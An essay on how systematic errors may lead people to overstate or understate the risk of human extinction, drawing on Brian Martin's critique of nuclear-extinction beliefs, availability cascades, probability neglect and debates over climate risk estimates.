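# Biases in beliefs about human extinction risk

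## What counts as overstating or understating an extinction risk

Biases in beliefs about human extinction are systematic errors that lead people to judge extinction more likely, or less likely, than the evidence warrants. Proposed causes of extinction include natural events, such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, and human-made dangers, such as nuclear war, climate change, engineered disease and artificial intelligence. Well-informed people disagree widely about most of these risks. Since nobody can settle the dispute by waiting to see who was right, each side often attributes the other's view to psychological or political motives. The worried are said to exaggerate in order to rouse the public or excuse their own passivity, and the unworried to avoid thinking about something frightening. Brian Martin (1982), in *Critique of nuclear extinction*, listed such motives for people who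 believed that nuclear war would kill everyone. Before asking whether such motives are at work, one needs to know what would make a belief about extinction risk wrong.

Extinction risk is the probability that no human beings remain alive by a stated date, so the figure depends on the date. A chance of 1 in 1,000 a year comes to about 1% over a decade and 9.5% over a century. Two people who hold the same view can therefore give very different figures if one thinks in years and the other in centuries.

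Extinction risk is often confused with existential risk and global catastrophic risk. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) explain that existential risk also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and that global catastrophic risk covers serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. To cause extinction, a catastrophe has to kill virtually everyone, in every kind of environment that people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The diseases that European colonists carried to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population without wiping it out. Some people who seem to exaggerate the risk are only speaking loosely, and say "the end of humanity" when they mean the end of modern society.

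### The event and its severity

The extinction risk from any one cause is the probability that the event happens multiplied by the probability that it kills everyone if it does. The second probability is a matter of severity, which means how much harm an event would do if it happened. Suppose two people agree that the chance of a major war this century is 30%. If one thinks such a war would have a 1% chance of causing extinction and the other thinks 50%, their estimates of the extinction risk from war will be 0.3% and 15%, a fiftyfold difference.

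A person can exaggerate the severity of an event while reasonably believing that it is likely. Martin thought the peace movement exaggerated the severity of nuclear war, though he himself considered some sort of nuclear war virtually inevitable without radical social change.

The multiplication can also make a catastrophe that would rarely cause extinction look more dangerous. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If only 0.1% of nuclear wars ended in extinction, the lower figure would still give an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year. The 0.1% is an illustrative figure that nobody has measured.

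Multiplying the probabilities for each cause separately and adding the products also understates extinction risk, because it misses combinations of catastrophes. Many catastrophes look unable to cause human extinction alone, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it realistic that one might set off another, or that several might coincide.

### Sincere error and deliberate exaggeration

One way people reach a wrong figure is through motivated reasoning, which is sincere reasoning steered by what a person wants to be true or needs to justify. In the standard account, *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that wanting a conclusion affects which beliefs and strategies people bring to a question, but only within limits, because they also have to construct a seemingly reasonable justification for it. That limit is probably weak for extinction, because the evidence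 is so thin that a respectable argument for a high or a low figure is seldom hard to find. The conclusion a person wants can also be an unpleasant one. For example, someone who has done nothing about nuclear weapons may find it convenient to believe that nothing would help.

Strategic exaggeration means stating a danger as greater than one believes it to be, to influence others. A campaigner who thinks the risk is 1% but announces 10% has exaggerated strategically, even if the evidence supports 10%. An official who worries in private but reassures in public is strategically understating the risk. Martin thought that most people who spoke of nuclear extinction were sincere, but allowed that some of the statements he quoted might be rhetoric.

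A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment that requires no motive. For example, people may judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. Such rules of thumb save effort and often work well, as *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) explains, but they go wrong in regular ways. This one could lead people to overstate or understate extinction risk, since films offer many vivid examples of human extinction and history offers none.

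The effects of wishes and prior beliefs are hard to tell apart in practice. What people want to be true tends to coincide with what they already believe, so either could explain why someone dismisses an unwelcome study. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) discusses an experiment by Celniker and Ditto that tried to separate the two. Participants stated whether they thought a policy was effective and, separately, whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, some of them knowing its results and some not. Both belief and wish affected the ratings. Someone who alleges motivated reasoning without separating the two has shown very little. The legal scholar Dan Kahan points out in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that the charge easily becomes circular, when the only evidence that a person holds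 a belief because it is useful is that the belief is useful. To avoid this circularity, the accuser has to describe a concrete mechanism, such as a lopsided search for evidence, and show that it is operating.

### Belief, attention and priority

Some apparent biases about extinction concern how much attention people give the risk rather than how likely they think it is. A person may have a sensible estimate of the probability and never think about it, or think about little else. Hahn and Harris trace this distinction to the psychologist Macdougall, who in 1906 separated selective attention, which he considered unavoidable and mostly harmless, from distorted evaluation of what one has attended to. Selective attention can still lead to mistaken beliefs. Researchers have had trouble finding any direct effect of wishes on probability judgments in the laboratory, and where wishful thinking seems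 to occur outside it, one proposed explanation is "an unbiased evaluation of a biased body of evidence". Someone who reads only about nuclear near misses may reason well and still overestimate the risk, just as someone who reads only about failed predictions of doom may underestimate it.

How much priority a risk deserves is a separate question from how likely it is. Scope neglect is concern that fails to grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, and a person can show it while getting every probability right. Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, separated Jonathan Schell's claim in *The Fate of the Earth* that full-scale nuclear war has a good chance of leading to extinction from his claim that extinction matters immeasurably more than the largest massacre short of it. Physics and biology bear on the first claim, but the second is about value, so rejecting it does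 not mean understating a risk.

Being willing to act on a low probability also does not show that someone overestimates the risk. Doctors who refer patients because of a faint shadow on a mammogram will catch more cancers but raise more false alarms, and Hahn and Harris stress that this tendency is rational when one mistake is worse than the other. If missing a real danger is 1,000 times as bad as preparing for a false one, preparation is worthwhile at any probability above roughly 0.1%. Someone who urges preparation may therefore sound alarmist while putting the probability of disaster at only 0.2%.

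### Why a benchmark is so hard to find

Calling an estimate too high requires a standard to compare it with. In experiments in the 1960s, psychologists could compare participants' estimates with the correct answer. They drew coloured chips from one of two bags, the first holding 60% red chips and 40% blue, the second the reverse, and asked participants how sure they were which bag it was. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the correct answer. The rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A red chip is 1.5 times more probable from the mostly red bag (0.6 divided by 0.4). Participants moved their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, and the experimenters could measure the shortfall.

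Hahn and Harris would call a bias harmful only if people's judgments were wrong on average and across a wide range of contexts, and if the error reduced their accuracy. Much laboratory work does not meet that standard, and Hutmacher and colleagues note that in many studies of motivated reasoning it is unclear what an unbiased answer would be.

For extinction the trouble goes deeper. Suppose that one forecaster puts the risk at 5% a century and another at 0.1%. A century goes by and people are still here. The first forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 0.95 and the second had given it 0.999, so survival favours the second by 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05 to 1. An observer who began by finding the two equally credible should now lean towards the second by 51.3% to 48.7%. That is a tiny shift for a hundred years of waiting. At this rate it would take about eight centuries of survival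 to equal the evidence in a single red chip, and some six thousand years to reach odds of 20 to 1. Extinction, on the other hand, would favour the first forecaster by 50 to 1, with nobody left to notice. (The fact that only survivors can consult the record creates a further problem, which researchers call the anthropic shadow.)

Breaking the risk into parts helps somewhat. In *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, Alfano (2026) models the yearly chance of nuclear war as the rate of close calls multiplied by the chance that a close call escalates. He counts seven incidents between 1950 and 1991, about one every six years. If 1 in 100 such incidents would escalate, the yearly chance of war is about 0.17%; if 1 in 10 would, it is 1.7%. The count comes from historical archives, which have gaps, but the escalation probability is assumed because none of the incidents escalated. Alfano acknowledges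 that his estimates therefore depend mostly on his assumptions and little on the data. Even if we knew the exact chance of war, we would still have to estimate how severe it would be.

Researchers can only partly check estimates of extinction risk. If the same person gives very different probabilities when only the wording of a question changes, the answers cannot all be right. Forecasters can be scored on nearer and smaller events, though skill at predicting those may not carry over to extinction. New evidence can also support or undermine claims about how a catastrophe would kill people, such as by cold, hunger or radiation, even if the catastrophe never happens.

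### What humanity's survival so far does bound

Natural hazards are the exception, because people have lived with them for a very long time. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If every year carries the same chance μ of extinction from natural causes, the probability of lasting t years is e^(−μt), and a large μ makes so long a run very improbable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this to set ceilings:

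| Length of the record | Yearly rate | Chance of surviving so long at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | about 1 in 10 |

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below about 0.7% per century and probably below about 0.1%. The true risk may be much lower still. These limits cover natural hazards that nobody has identified yet, and they agree with the fossil record, in which the median human-like species lasted roughly 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps. Survivorship bias could undermine the limits only under assumptions that the paper calls implausible.

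For natural causes, humanity's survival record can show that a forecast overstates the risk. Suppose the two forecasters described earlier were estimating only the risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk were 0.1% a century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 centuries of our species' history would be about 14%. At 5% a century, it would be less than 1 in 10^44. The full record therefore counts decisively against the 5% forecast, although surviving any single century would barely count against it.

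None of this carries over to new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years, and applying the same formula to that period puts the one-in-ten ceiling on extinction from them at about 2.9% a year, which rules out almost no seriously held opinion. For a technology that nobody has built yet, there is no record to use. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues judge that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they admit that this judgment rests far more on speculation.

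The two kinds of hazard can also overlap. A government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the risk researcher Seth Baum cautions that the ceilings leave out how old hazards might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. The record still limits such claims a little. Anyone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 using the lowest ceiling.

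### Where the two sides part

Estimates of human-made dangers are so loosely constrained that the debate shifts to the people making the estimates. One disagreement is over whether fear of death might lead people to imagine everyone dying along with them or to deny the danger. Psychologists test for such effects by reminding participants of their own death, a condition called mortality salience. They also study symbolic immortality, the sense of living on through descendants, works or a culture, all of which extinction would take away.

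The sides also disagree about whether alarm moves people to act or gives them a reason to give up. They disagree about whether people's estimates run too high or too low, and the answer depends partly on elicitation, the way a probability is asked for, including the wording, the answer scale and any examples given. Each side also suspects the other's experts, whose funding, employers and reputations may reward a warning or a reassurance. Self-selection complicates that suspicion. People who already hold a view are more likely to join a field, an audience or a survey, so many specialists in a profession may be worried because worried people chose to join it, rather than because the work made them worry.

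## The case that extinction risk is exaggerated

The case that people exaggerate extinction risk usually combines an argument that the evidence does not support some frightening estimate with an explanation of why people believe the estimate anyway. The explanation is worth little without the argument, because if the evidence did support the estimate, no hidden motive would be needed to explain why people believe it.

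In 1982 Brian Martin, a physicist at the Australian National University who worked partly on models of the stratosphere, argued against the belief that nuclear war would cause human extinction. He was active in the peace movement, so he was criticising his own side, and until a few years earlier he had assumed the worst about nuclear war himself. He knew that some readers would take him for an apologist for the military, but he thought that a war killing several hundred million people would be one of the greatest disasters in history, and reason enough to oppose nuclear weapons. He thought the belief in extinction was false and left the movement unprepared, because activists who were sure that everyone would die had no plan for what he expected, which was billions of survivors, many of them under governments that had declared emergencies and rounded up dissidents.

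### What a nuclear war would do

Martin estimated that a war in which most of the world's nuclear weapons exploded would kill 400 to 450 million people through blast, heat and early fallout, mainly in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. Starvation and epidemics might kill several hundred million more if farming or the economy broke down, though he called this very uncertain. Even then, some 4 billion people, about nine-tenths of the world's population, would survive. Most of them lived in places neither side had much reason to bomb, such as South America, Africa and India.

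For everyone to die, something would have to kill people far from the explosions, and he considered the possible causes. Radioactive dust that drifts around the world loses most of its radioactivity on the way, so it would cause cancers and genetic defects over decades without threatening the species. Very large explosions send nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere, where they destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light, but the superpowers were replacing their biggest warheads with larger numbers of smaller ones, whose fireballs do not rise as high. Smoke from fires might block enough sunlight to ruin a harvest. This danger soon became famous as nuclear winter, and the climate scientist Barrie Pittock later criticised him over it.

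The direct effects of the bombs seemed even less likely to kill everyone. Jonathan Schell had described a 10,000-megaton attack on the United States (a megaton is the force of a million tons of high explosive). Martin agreed that this could kill three-quarters of Americans or more. But he put the whole Soviet arsenal at about 7,500 megatons and the American one at 3,500, and doubted that even half of the Soviet weapons would reach the United States. Killing most people on Earth would take another 10,000 megatons for Europe, another 10,000 for China, and so on.

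This argument is strong for blast and local fallout, which kill people near the target, but weaker for famine, which can spread through trade. In *Extinction politics* (1984), Martin dismissed the idea that poor countries depend on the West as "Western self-centredness", and argued that in many ways they would be better off without the West. His examples were cash crops and fresh fish flown from Bangladesh to Europe. He did not work out what would happen to countries that import grain, fuel or fertiliser.

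Martin also wrote that, without positive evidence, statements that nuclear war will kill all or most people should count as exaggerations. This demanding standard is fair to someone like Lord Mountbatten, who had declared in 1979 that "there will be no survivors". It is less fair to someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% in case scientists have missed something. Scientists had missed hazards before, as the threat to ozone first became public in 1974 and the threat from smoke in 1982, and Martin himself thought it likely that further major hazards remained unstudied. The lack of evidence that a war would kill everyone justifies a low probability of extinction, but doesn't establish how low it should be.

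### The overkill calculation

Many people based their belief in extinction on "overkill", the claim that the superpowers could kill everyone on Earth several times over. Philip Noel-Baker, a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, said in 1971 that they could do it three or four times, and that some people said ten. Martin thought that such figures came from scaling up the bombing of Hiroshima, and he reconstructed the sum:

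- The Hiroshima bomb had the force of 13,000 tons of high explosive. Estimates of the dead range from 60,000 to over 200,000. A middle figure of 130,000 gives ten deaths per ton.
- A full-scale war might involve 6,500 megatons, which is 500,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.
- Multiplying 130,000 deaths by 500,000 gives 65,000 million, more than 12 times the world's population at the time.

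The last step wrongly assumes that deaths rise in proportion to explosive power. On that assumption, a bomb 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima would have killed 130 million people there, but the city had only about 250,000. A war of 6,500 megatons would use 500 bombs of that size. If each killed 250,000 people, the total would be 125 million, less than one twenty-fifth of the world's population.

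Large bombs also waste much of their force. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of a bomb's power, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful devastates a circle ten times as wide, with 100 times the area.

The figure of 125 million is not a forecast either, and it is far below Martin's own estimate. Real arsenals contain many smaller weapons, which do more damage than a few large ones with the same total explosive yield, and many cities are larger than Hiroshima was. The calculation shows only that the size of the arsenals does not imply extinction. It does not include survivors of the bombs who could die from smoke or the collapse of trade.

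Martin describes an earlier case of the same mistake. In the 1930s, British military planners took casualty figures from the few air raids of the First World War and assumed that deaths would rise in proportion to the weight of bombs. From such assumptions, Noel-Baker and others predicted that the next war would obliterate civilisation. The Second World War showed that the planners had greatly overestimated the casualties per ton. This example supports Martin's claim that people exaggerate the effects of war, but it also suggests that they can do so without any of the motives he attributed to peace activists, since the planners were extrapolating from very little data.

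Martin found a subtler error in Schell's book. Schell often introduced a worst case as a possibility and then treated it as settled in later steps. He assumed that a nuclear attack would always start a firestorm, that people would have to stay in shelters for the longest time anyone had suggested, and that ecosystems and survivors would cope badly. For Martin, this explained why he and Schell had read the same scientific sources and reached such different conclusions.

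Suppose an argument for extinction needs five things to go wrong, each with a one-in-five chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five happen is 1 in 3,125, even though each sounds plausible. But if one underlying fact would cause all five, such as ecosystems being much more fragile than biologists think, the chance could be close to one in five. Someone who accuses a writer of piling up worst cases therefore also has to show that the cases are largely independent. Martin did not do this for Schell's list, though he did show that several items were improbable even on their own. For example, the ozone layer is naturally about half as thick at the equator as at middle latitudes, yet blindness is not known to be more common there.

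### Twelve reasons for believing the worst

Martin rejected the physical argument, then proposed twelve reasons why people might believe it. Later experiments bear on three of them. One is that believing the worst excuses people from doing anything. Another is that people who fear death may find it less threatening if everyone else dies too. The third is that campaigners describe a bigger threat when a smaller one has failed to rouse people to action.

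The remaining nine concern guilt, politics, habit and attention. One is a fear of seeming defeatist. Activists may feel that planning for the aftermath of a nuclear war means accepting that it will happen, or even wanting it. Believing that nobody would survive removes this problem, because there would be no aftermath to plan for. Martin thought the worry was confused, since trade unionists can discuss what to do if a strike fails without hoping that it will.

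Martin suggested that guilt about neglecting other causes may work in a similar way. People who spend all their time on nuclear weapons have none left for hunger, poverty or racial injustice, and they can justify that choice more easily if they believe a nuclear war would kill more people. If he is right, activists who work only on nuclear weapons should give higher estimates of the death toll than those who divide their time. But we would expect the same pattern without any bias, because people who already believe that nuclear war would kill everyone have good reason to work on nothing else.

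Opposition to the military may also push estimates up. Military planners tend to give low casualty figures, and their opponents assume the true figures are higher. Martin described the unconscious reasoning as follows: a militarist thinks a war would kill 100 million people and still wants more weapons; I am totally opposed to such a war; therefore it would kill 500 million, or everyone. This confuses how bad something is with how strongly one objects to it. The planner and the activist could agree on 100 million deaths and still disagree about what to do, because they have different values. Martin also thought activists judged one another this way, so anyone who gave a moderate estimate risked seeming only weakly opposed to war.

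Martin also linked belief in nuclear extinction to where most activists lived. Of the likely causes of millions of deaths, he argued, only nuclear war would mainly kill people in rich, white, western societies. Hunger and related diseases might well have killed more people over the previous 50 to 100 years than a global nuclear war would, but most of those people were poor and lived elsewhere. He suggested that westerners mistook a threat to their own societies for a threat to humanity, and assumed that the rest of the world could not survive without them. If he is right, surveys should find that belief in nuclear extinction is less common in India or Brazil than among equally well-informed people in Britain.

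The peace movement's own fears may have contributed. A nuclear war would mean that people who had spent years trying to prevent one had worked in vain. Martin suggested that they might unconsciously confuse the end of their efforts with the end of the world. He gave no examples, and this seems the hardest of his reasons to test.

Attachment to ordinary life is easier to recognise. People organise their lives around jobs, mortgages, children and plans for retirement. Survivors of a nuclear war would have to find food and shelter in a world where skills such as writing advertising copy or running a government department were useless. Martin thought extinction might be easier to contemplate, because it would end all those worries. His only evidence was his own experience. After reading about the effects of nuclear war, he took quite some time to get used to the idea that he might survive one.

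Martin's most political explanation was that fear of extinction and reliance on national leaders reinforce each other. He believed that war had its roots in the state, the military and other hierarchical institutions, and that removing those roots could take decades or centuries. If the next crisis might kill everyone, there is no time for that, and the only hope is to persuade leaders to disarm. Anything that might destabilise governments also starts to look reckless. Martin cited the astronomer Carl Sagan, who ended a magazine article on nuclear winter by urging readers to write to the American and Soviet presidents. In turn, he argued, people whose only strategy is appealing to leaders have to keep making the danger sound worse. Anyone who doubts Martin's politics has less reason to accept this explanation, since writing to presidents is a sensible response if presidents can reduce the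 danger.

The last two reasons concern what gets people's attention, and neither requires the believer to have a motive for the belief. Martin argued that the media favour drama and death and give prominence to people who predict the worst. He also thought that people treat sudden disasters as more important than slow ones with the same death toll. For example, a plane crash gets much more publicity than deaths on the roads.

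Martin measured none of these effects. He inferred the motives from their plausibility, granted that the importance of most of them might be disputed, and said he was raising them for discussion. That was reasonable for an activist writing to other activists, but later writers cannot cite the list as evidence that people are biased.

Some of the reasons could also explain the opposite belief equally well. Martin wrote that nuclear war threatens people's routines so badly that many people put it out of their minds. If attachment to routine can lead one person to believe in extinction and another to ignore the danger, we can't use it to judge whether someone's estimate is too high or too low. Listing twelve explanations doesn't make up for not having tested them.

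Some of the explanations would be fairly easy to test. To see whether hostility to the military raises estimates, researchers could show people the same casualty figure, tell half of them it came from a general and the other half it came from a peace group, and then ask for their own estimates. If Martin is right, committed opponents of the military would give higher numbers when told the figure came from the general. But that could also be reasonable if they had found generals' figures unreliable in the past, so the researchers would have to ask about that too.

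### How a belief can outrun its evidence

Martin looked mostly for motives inside each believer. Economists and legal scholars have since described how a group can come to exaggerate a danger even when most of its members are trying to get it right. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe an "availability cascade," in which the more people talk about a danger, the more easily it comes to mind and the likelier it seems, so still more people talk about it. A striking event usually starts the cascade.

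A cascade combines two kinds of influence. Informational influence leads people who know little about a danger to adopt the belief that others seem to hold. Reputational influence leads people to say what they expect others to approve of, whatever they privately think.

Informational influence can mislead a group of sensible people. Suppose that people take turns drawing a chip from one of the two bags used in the psychology experiments, where one bag is 60% red and the other 60% blue. Each person looks at their chip in private, puts it back and announces which bag they think it came from. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by their own chip. If the first two people both say "blue", the third should say "blue" even after drawing a red chip, because two blue chips outweigh one red one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so from the third person on, the announcements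 add no new information, even though the agreement looks more and more impressive.

If the bag is the mostly red one, the group settles on the wrong answer about 31% of the time (0.4² divided by 0.4² + 0.6²). If 100 people pooled their chips and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time. A cascade therefore makes the number of people who hold a belief a poor guide to its truth, but those people could as easily be too calm as too worried.

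Kuran and Sunstein stress that learning from others in this way is not irrational. They also note that people with good information of their own may resist a cascade, and that a cascade can stay within a small group, such as a core of activists who share a political aim. The peace movement of the early 1980s seems to fit this description. Most of its members had to rely on others for the physics, and Martin, who could check it, describes overkill as an "article of faith" among them. He also described reputational pressure, years before the theory of cascades, when he remarked that moderate estimates made an activist look lukewarm.

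Some people try to start cascades deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs and say that they exist throughout society and can have selfish or altruistic aims. Environmental groups publicise disasters such as Chernobyl to win support for tighter regulation, while companies publicise lawsuits with enormous damages to win support for limiting such awards. These campaigns often do good by getting people to discuss neglected problems, but they can also cause widespread mistakes. Their main examples of costly mistakes are the scares over toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, Alar (a chemical that growers sprayed on apples) and the crash of TWA Flight 800.

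Scientists could investigate whether the waste at Love Canal was making people ill, but nobody can check a probability of extinction that way, so it is much harder to tell whether a belief in it has spread too far. The theory explains how exaggeration could arise. Showing that it did would require evidence that people's beliefs followed what others were saying more closely than they followed the science.

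Martin's history of the peace movement suggests that the belief that nuclear war would kill everyone did not depend on the reasons given for it, since the belief persisted as the reasons changed. In the 1950s, Martin writes, people thought that fallout would kill everyone, as it does in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. When that proved to have almost no scientific support, many turned to the loss of the ozone layer, which was the main basis of Schell's 1982 book. The scientific case for extinction through ozone loss had also largely collapsed by the time the book appeared, and nuclear winter then became the new reason.

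The same history can also support more worry. Each time scientists examined nuclear war more closely, they found an important effect that nobody had considered, so it was reasonable to expect more. Deciding between these interpretations requires knowing whether the same people moved from one argument to the next. Someone who believed in extinction through fallout, then through ozone loss, then through cold, without ever becoming less confident, was probably not following the evidence. If different people became worried at each stage because of what scientists had just found, they may not have been biased. Martin writes mostly about movements and says little about how individuals changed their minds.

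### Probability neglect and failed predictions of doom

Fear can also make people less sensitive to how likely an outcome is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect in a 2002 article of that name. As evidence, he discussed an experiment in which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. A typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the loss and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the amounts were $7 and $10, so making it 99 times as likely raised what people would pay by less than half.

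If people feel about extinction as they do about the shock, a vivid description of everyone dying could worry them almost as much at odds of 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in 100. Acting on a small probability can be sensible, but reacting in nearly the same way to probabilities that differ a thousandfold is a mistake. The experiment also shows that probability neglect can cause too little concern. People facing an almost certain shock offered only $3 more to avoid it than people who would very probably escape it. Fear may have led people to give too much weight to the low chance and too little to the high one.

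Overreacting to a risk also does harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) criticises the rule that governments should regulate an activity even when nobody has shown that it is likely to do significant harm. He argues that the strong version of this rule gives no guidance, because regulation and inaction both create risks and so the rule forbids both. Choosing between them requires estimating probabilities, however roughly.

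The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that false alarms about doom can themselves be dangerous. His examples are American fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which helped drive the nuclear arms race, and fears that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons, which helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pinker also argues that people have a limited capacity for worry, and that if they hear about too many ways the world could end, they may conclude that nothing is worth doing. He takes nuclear war and climate change seriously, but wants people to treat them as problems to solve rather than signs of an approaching apocalypse.

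Pinker suspects that pessimists have an unfair advantage in public debate because people tend to see gloomy forecasters as serious and caring, and cheerful ones as salesmen or fools. He cites experiments in which readers judged a reviewer who attacked a book more competent than one who praised it, and suggests that critics of society benefit in the same way. If so, forecasters have a reason to be gloomy even if they don't intend to mislead anyone. However, the experiments were about book reviews, and forecasters who predict human extinction may also seem like cranks.

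He also relies on past predictions, many of which were wrong. For example, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said around 1960 that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years at most. Failures like this count heavily against people who claim certainty, but much less against people who give modest probabilities. Suppose someone warned of 20 independent catastrophes and none of them happened. If they had given each a 50% chance, the chance that none would happen would be about one in a million. If they had given each a 5% chance, it would be about 36%, so the failures would be only weak evidence against their estimates.

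The record of extinction predictions is one-sided, because no one would survive to record a correct one. People also sometimes avert a disaster because they believed the warning. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed to phase them out. The worst never came, but it would be odd to call the warning a false alarm. Learning from the record requires separating predictions that were mistaken from those that failed because people acted on them.

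### Checking a single estimate

Arguments about human psychology or past failures can only show that an estimate might be too high. The philosopher David Thorstad instead examines individual estimates in a series of posts called "Exaggerating the risks", which he describes in *Blog update* (Thorstad, 2023). The estimates come from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Thorstad is an unusual critic because he agrees with much of their philosophy, including the view that people should choose whatever has the best expected consequences, but disagrees with them about how high the risks are.

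Thorstad's first example is climate change. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that climate change would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000. Existential catastrophes include a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Thorstad argues that Ord gives too little support for this figure. He then uses a long report on climate change by the researcher John Halstead to look for any way warming could cause such a catastrophe. He considers crop failure, heat stress, rising seas, tipping points and the evidence from past climates. He also considers the moist and runaway greenhouse effects, in which warming would drive so much water into the air that the planet could eventually lose its oceans. He concludes that a large estimate of the near-term risk has no credible scientific basis.

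The argument depends partly on how much warming to expect. According to *Climate change and longtermism*, a summary of Halstead's report, the chance of 6°C of warming under current policies once seemed to be more than 10% but now seems to be well below 1%. Burning all the fossil fuels would most likely cause 7°C of warming, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9.5°C. Halstead's best guess, which appears in *What The Most Detailed Report Ever Compiled On Existential Risks From Climate*, is that the indirect risk of existential catastrophe from climate change is about 1 in 100,000, and he says he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000.

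The existential risk from extreme warming is the chance of that warming multiplied by the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. Suppose that the chance of 6°C of warming is 1%, and that only warming of at least that much could cause an existential catastrophe. Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 would then require a 10% chance of catastrophe if the world warmed that much, while Halstead's best guess would require only 0.1%. If the chance of 6°C is well below 1%, Ord's figure requires an even higher chance of catastrophe. Thorstad's case is therefore strongest against people who still use the older, more alarming forecasts of warming.

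Some experts on climate and societal collapse think such reassurance goes too far. The philosopher William MacAskill argued that most regions could still grow crops after 15°C of warming. In *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022), the climate scientist Timothy Lenton calls this "complete nonsense", because even 3°C of warming would cause major problems in finding places fit for people and farming. Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of civilisations, says that 10°C would expose billions of people to lethal heat, displace billions and, in the long term, cause a mass extinction.

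These are serious objections to any suggestion that extreme warming would be manageable. They do not refute an estimate of existential risk, because a catastrophe can kill or displace billions of people and still leave many survivors. Neither Lenton nor Kemp gives a probability that nobody would survive or that civilisation would never recover. But their objections make it harder to be confident that the severity is as low as 0.1%.

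A more direct reply to Thorstad is that nobody can know enough to justify such a low number. One reader of *Summary of John Halstead's book-length report on existential* agrees with the argument's general direction but doubts that such reasoning can make anyone more than 99.9% confident. The reader points out that Halstead's estimate implies a chance of runaway warming below 1 in 100,000, which seems hard to justify even though climate models suggest that such warming will not happen. Another reader adds that warming might lead to wars over resources, perhaps fought with nuclear or biological weapons.

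To illustrate the first reader's point, suppose there is a 1% chance that Halstead has overlooked something important, and that the true risk in that case is 1 in 100. This possibility contributes a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times his best guess of 1 in 100,000. Mistakes in the other direction cannot cancel this out, because they can lower his estimate only to zero. Anyone who gives a very low probability is therefore also claiming that their argument is very unlikely to be wrong. However, the chance of such an oversight would have to be 10% to bring the risk up to Ord's figure, and nothing in the readers' comments shows that it is that high.

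Ord's figure thus looks high, though it matches the upper limit that Halstead could barely accept. Thorstad concludes more broadly that estimates of existential risk can be too high by orders of magnitude. He next examined a report on artificial intelligence, and planned to cover engineered disease later. Martin would probably have approved of checking such dangers one by one. In 1983 he wrote that biological warfare and genetic engineering seemed more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, but admitted that this might be because he had studied them less closely.

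Thorstad's method avoids the main weakness of Martin's list, because he can show that an estimate lacks support without guessing at anyone's motives. It is less suited to showing that effective altruists tend to exaggerate, because Thorstad looks for leading estimates that seem too high. Even if half of a group's estimates were too high and half too low, someone searching for exaggerations would find plenty. To detect a general tendency, a researcher would have to choose estimates without knowing whether they were too high or too low, and count both kinds of error with equal care.

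## The case that extinction risk is played down

A balanced count of biases would also include reasons why people might underestimate extinction risk. Writers have proposed many, but some explain why people would feel too little concern or fail to act, rather than why they would underestimate the probability. For example, a man without a smoke alarm may think that fires are rare, or he may worry about fires but never buy an alarm.

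### Making what nobody can imagine

The German philosopher Günther Anders argued in *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956) that people's fear of nuclear weapons was "by far too small" because their imagination had not kept up with their technology. A person can mourn one victim or repent of one murder, but these feelings do not grow with the number of dead as the power to kill does, and a whole city of corpses remains "a mere word". Imagining the consequences of an act normally holds people back from it, so Anders thought people would resist an act less if it was too large to imagine. He wrote that it is harder to murder one person than to drop a bomb that kills countless people.

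He thought the division of labour made this worse. Thousands of people contribute to a nuclear weapon, and each sees only a small part of the work, so they can all do their jobs conscientiously and still help to kill everyone.

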